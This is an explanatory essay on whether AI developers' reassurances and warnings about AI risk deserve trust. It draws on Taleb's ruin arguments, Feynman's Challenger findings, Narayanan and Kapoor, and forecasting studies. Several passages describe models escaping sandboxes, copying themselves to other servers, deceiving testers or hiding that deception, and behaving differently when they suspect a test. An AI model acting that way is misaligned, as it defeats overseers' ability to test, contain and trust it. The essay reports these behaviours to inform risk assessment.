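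Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. The carpenter fallacy is the stronger form of this claim, and the flawed wheel is a counterexample. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. The ruin theorems do settle it for a gambler, but they cannot show that planting a crop is the same kind of gamble.

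The remaining defence is that skills carry over from one field to the other. Ballantyne finds that they often don't. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Skills carry over best when two problems share an underlying structure. Boys who had learned how water bends light, for instance, adjusted their aim more quickly when experimenters changed the depth of an underwater target. The mathematics of roulette will help with ecosystems if ecosystems resemble long sequences of bets, and finding out whether they do requires some knowledge of ecology.

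A probabilist can avoid trespassing by making a conditional claim, which Ballantyne treats as part of the expert's own field. For example, the probabilist can correctly say that if a technology repeatedly exposes the world to an independent chance of ruin, ruin is almost certain in the end. The probabilist needs help only to establish whether a technology does this. Ballantyne suspects that answering most important questions requires trespassing, and suggests that people should never do it alone.

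Other writers are more relaxed about trespassing. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they say a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, by which they mean taking other people's opinions very seriously while thinking a question through. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* reads Ballantyne as telling people to stick to their own fields, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a good question for both sides here, because geneticists and probabilists each have an obvious reason to claim the safety of crops as a question for their own field.

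### The space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he compared the estimates he had heard of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a single flight. Working engineers put it near 1 in 100 and management near 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

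Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. One accident can't establish a rate, but over the whole programme NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers, who were closest to the hardware, had estimated the risk much more accurately than the managers.

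The managers were also part of the builder's organization, so the case does not justify trusting whatever a builder announces. One explanation Feynman offered was that they sincerely believed their figure, which he wrote would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers (reproduced in Laboratorium, 2003).

Feynman's other main criticism is one that Taleb and his co-authors could have made. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, on earlier flights that landed safely, and officials had taken this as a sign that the seals could withstand it. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". Recognizing the danger took both an inspection of the seals to find the erosion and an understanding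 that a run of safe landings did not make it harmless.

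## Should AI developers be trusted on the risk of AI?

Hardly anyone has used the term "carpenter fallacy" about AI, and there is no sign that any of its five inventors has. Taleb's reported warnings about AI are about financial risk. In February 2026 he told Bloomberg that the rally in AI shares depended too heavily on a few companies and that some software firms might go bankrupt, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, classes the harm he described as economic. Neither source gives his view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

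Taleb's co-author Rupert Read goes further in *What is to be done?*. He doubts that anyone will build a genuine superintelligence, but thinks that "stupid AI" could still destroy or massively diminish humanity, for instance through dangerous synthetic biology or an accidental nuclear war. He adds that the danger from people who profit from AI is "probably under-hyped", an objection to their financial interest rather than their skill.

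The argument is easier to find under other names. *Against Conflating Expertise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares trusting AI engineers about the effects of AI with expecting a master printing-press mechanic of Gutenberg's day to foresee the effects of printing. The post applies this to both Geoffrey Hinton, who favours safety measures, and Yann LeCun, who wants fewer restrictions. Taleb would consult a probabilist, but the post recommends polymaths, suggesting the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

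A commenter asked for other inventions whose consequences outsiders had predicted better than the inventors. The reply cited the internet and nuclear weapons, and credited the novelist Wilkie Collins with an early version of mutually assured destruction. The question still needs a better answer, because one novelist who turned out to be right is weak evidence when nobody has counted the novelists who were wrong.

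The philosopher Huw Price's criticism is closer to the original complaint about skill. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) says that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He says that well-qualified commentators on AI have overlooked this, the kind of mistake Taleb and his co-authors would expect from people who know a technology well.

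### Reassurance and alarm

The argument applies most obviously to a developer that vouches for its own product. Suppose a company tests a new model in a sandbox (an enclosed test environment), finds that the model breaks out in 3% of scenarios, and rates the risk of serious harm as low.

Measuring that 3% is a builder's job, and the company is probably as good at it as anyone. Deciding whether 3% makes the risk "low" takes a different kind of judgement. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in 100 independent scenarios would be about 95%. This doesn't make the rating wrong, because a breach in a sandbox is far from ruinous. But a probabilist would want to know how often the model will be in such a position in real use, and what it could damage there.

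OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, assesses its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes successive layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to monitoring during internal use and safeguards after release. The company is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard. This admission concedes a good part of the complaint about skill. The complaint about interest applies to who makes the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of its board oversees the decisions.

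The argument counts equally against developers' alarm. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed him. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. By Taleb's argument, training models no more qualifies developers to make that estimate than to declare the models safe.

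Hubinger could fairly answer that alignment researchers study how AI goes wrong, which makes them more like the shuttle engineers who inspected the O-rings than like carpenters. But they can inspect only existing models, and City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger thinks the risk from those is low. He fears a future superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems, so his estimate of that risk depends on arguments about a system that nobody has examined.

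The precautionary principle applies differently to AI developers' reassurances and warnings, because a false reassurance could end in ruin, while a false alarm would usually cause only delay. This is a reason to act more cautiously, but it doesn't make a warning more likely to be true.

### Warnings against interest

Many people would give more weight to a builder's warning than to a builder's reassurance, because the builder has something to lose by warning. Coxon, for example, left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

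A warning from an employee with shares can change a listener's estimate of the danger much more than a reassurance, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the employee calls the company's AI safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 70% of the time when it is dangerous, and otherwise gives a warning. A listener who began by thinking danger and safety equally likely should put the chance of danger at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or 42%, after a reassurance, and at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, after a warning.

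The calculation assumes that the employee can tell danger from safety. If the employee warned 30% of the time whether or not there was danger, a warning would leave the listener's estimate at 50%, however much money it cost the employee. Giving up shares is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, but no evidence that he can estimate the chance of extinction.

It also assumes that warnings go against the builder's interest. Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI are talking up their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and some took it for "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios points out that prominent figures have said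 similar things for years. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". This record makes it less likely that the post was a stunt for the share sale, though a company can still profit from a belief its staff sincerely hold.

According to SiliconANGLE, the investor Azeem Azhar proposed judging Anthropic's sincerity by whether it lists the risk in its S-1, the document that a US company files before selling shares. This is a weak test because companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a mention of extinction would show little about what the directors believe.

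If a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm even when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one such resignation is about 95%. One resignation is therefore very weak evidence that something is wrong. Axios says it has talked to dozens of insiders for months and found them "increasingly spooked", which is harder to dismiss. But they work in a few buildings and read the same internal reports, so their opinions are far from independent.

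Coxon's critics mostly asked for his reasons. Fortune (2026) quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and wanted specific instances of negligence that someone could correct. Without such specifics, the public can only defer to him or ignore him.

### Looking for a probabilist

One candidate for the role of probabilist is a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil who now writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) explains that a well-run refinery routinely accepts very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source. For AI, the essay uses the median estimate of the chance of extinction from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. It compares this with the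 limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in 1,000,000. The lower estimate, 5%, is about 17,000 times Compton's limit.

The comparison is alarming, but the 5% figure came from AI experts, who are the carpenters in Taleb's analogy. The risk assessor had to ask them for the odds, just as a gambler would have to ask the carpenter about a flawed wheel. The essay concedes that traditional methods of risk assessment "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. Compton's colleagues were also builders, and they could calculate the risk of their own work because they understood the physics.

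In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They explain that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class, but extinction by AI has no reference class. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but no accepted theory allows the same for technological progress and politics. Estimates of AI extinction risk therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

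They think a forecaster's track record can't show that these estimates are reliable. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that, under one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. They assume that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 forecasts might be enough, but nobody has a record that long either.

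They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then work with others who believe the same. This bias can arise without a financial interest, and a course in probability wouldn't remove it.

Models of the risk also depend heavily on assumptions about mechanisms, which probability theory cannot supply. In a "Swiss cheese" model, disaster happens only if every layer of protection fails. With four independent layers, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If one layer's failure raises the chance that each of the other three fails to 80%, the risk is about 26%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no idea how strong the layers are should estimate a higher risk than first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another. Vredenburgh,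 in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that one such model omits some of the ways an existential threat could arise, and that including them would complicate it.

None of this means that AI is safe. The blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the risk at 33%, calls treating ignorance as a reason for calm the "safe uncertainty fallacy". His *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that every possible future is remote, that disaster from AI deserves no special attention, and that "we should take the plunge". Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake. They say that a government needs more than a made-up number to justify restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models.

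Taleb and colleagues would not need a probability estimate. They write that judging whether a risk is systemic "relies on probability theory without computing probabilities", and they apply their principle whether the probabilities are large or small, known or unknown. They also advise removing the source of a threat rather than adding something new to counter it, which would count against a company that builds powerful AI to make AI safe.

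But ignorance alone cannot justify precaution. If it could, governments would have to prepare for an alien invasion, a comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make. AI is different because companies are building it now, copies of one model can run in many places at once, and models in tests sometimes show an ability or tendency to copy themselves to another server. These are facts about mechanisms, which developers know best, so their testimony is worth more on whether a disaster is possible and how it might start than on whether its probability is 1% or 10%.

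Outsiders know more than developers about how society adopts a technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where safety is critical. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that biosecurity is the most concrete catastrophic risk. Slow adoption offers little protection against that risk, since a person trying to make a pathogen can use AI before hospitals approve it.

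### Forecasters and AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, is the most direct comparison of AI builders' colleagues with skilled forecasters. AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less.

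Superforecasters are the closest thing to probabilists with a track record, and their estimate of the risk was about an eighth of the experts'. But their record on AI is poor. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked four of the tournament's questions about AI progress. Three were about benchmark scores, and one was about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

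Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, though the subject experts were less wrong. Anyone who expects slow progress has a reason to expect little danger this century, so these misses cast some doubt on the 0.38% estimate. They don't show that the 3% estimate is right, because predicting a test score is very different from predicting extinction.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), tested something closer to the complaint about training. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. So a person can be an expert in AI and know little about the arguments for its danger, much as Taleb and his co-authors say of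 geneticists. The survey can't show that learning the arguments improves people's judgement, since people who already worry are more likely to read about them.

### What developers can see

Developers work with models that the public has never used, so Axios concludes that it would be "reckless" not to take their warnings seriously. Developers are also the first to know when something goes wrong during training, and a probabilist outside the company cannot account for an accident before hearing of it.

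Developers also know how they trained a model, which affects what a test result means. The MIRI essay uses a distinction from refineries between evident failures, which operators notice in normal running, and hidden ones, such as a stuck valve that isn't needed until there is a fire. A model caught deceiving its testers is an evident failure. If the developer then trains it to pass that test, it may stop deceiving, or it may get better at hiding deception. The two outcomes can look the same from outside, so a tester who doesn't know about the training may think the problem is fixed when it is only hidden.

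Outside testers can find reasons to doubt a developer's assurance that its model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release. If such a tester found that a model often suspected it was being tested, the developer's good results would be weaker evidence of safety, because the model might behave worse when it didn't suspect a test.

Independent reviewers can also compare companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, while OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of external testers. Such grades measure how carefully a company looks for danger, and even the most careful company could still face a large risk.

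OpenAI has supported two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. AI companies have also discussed auditing each other, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. A rival would have the technical skill and little reason to flatter, but it would share the industry's interest in being allowed to keep building AI, and it might be no better at judging the risk of rare disasters.

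Auditors would have more to check if companies published estimates of their residual risk, the danger they think remains after all their precautions. MIRI's risk assessor knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate by December 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections would apply to any such estimate, but publishing it with the reasoning behind it would at least let outsiders see which assumptions to challenge.
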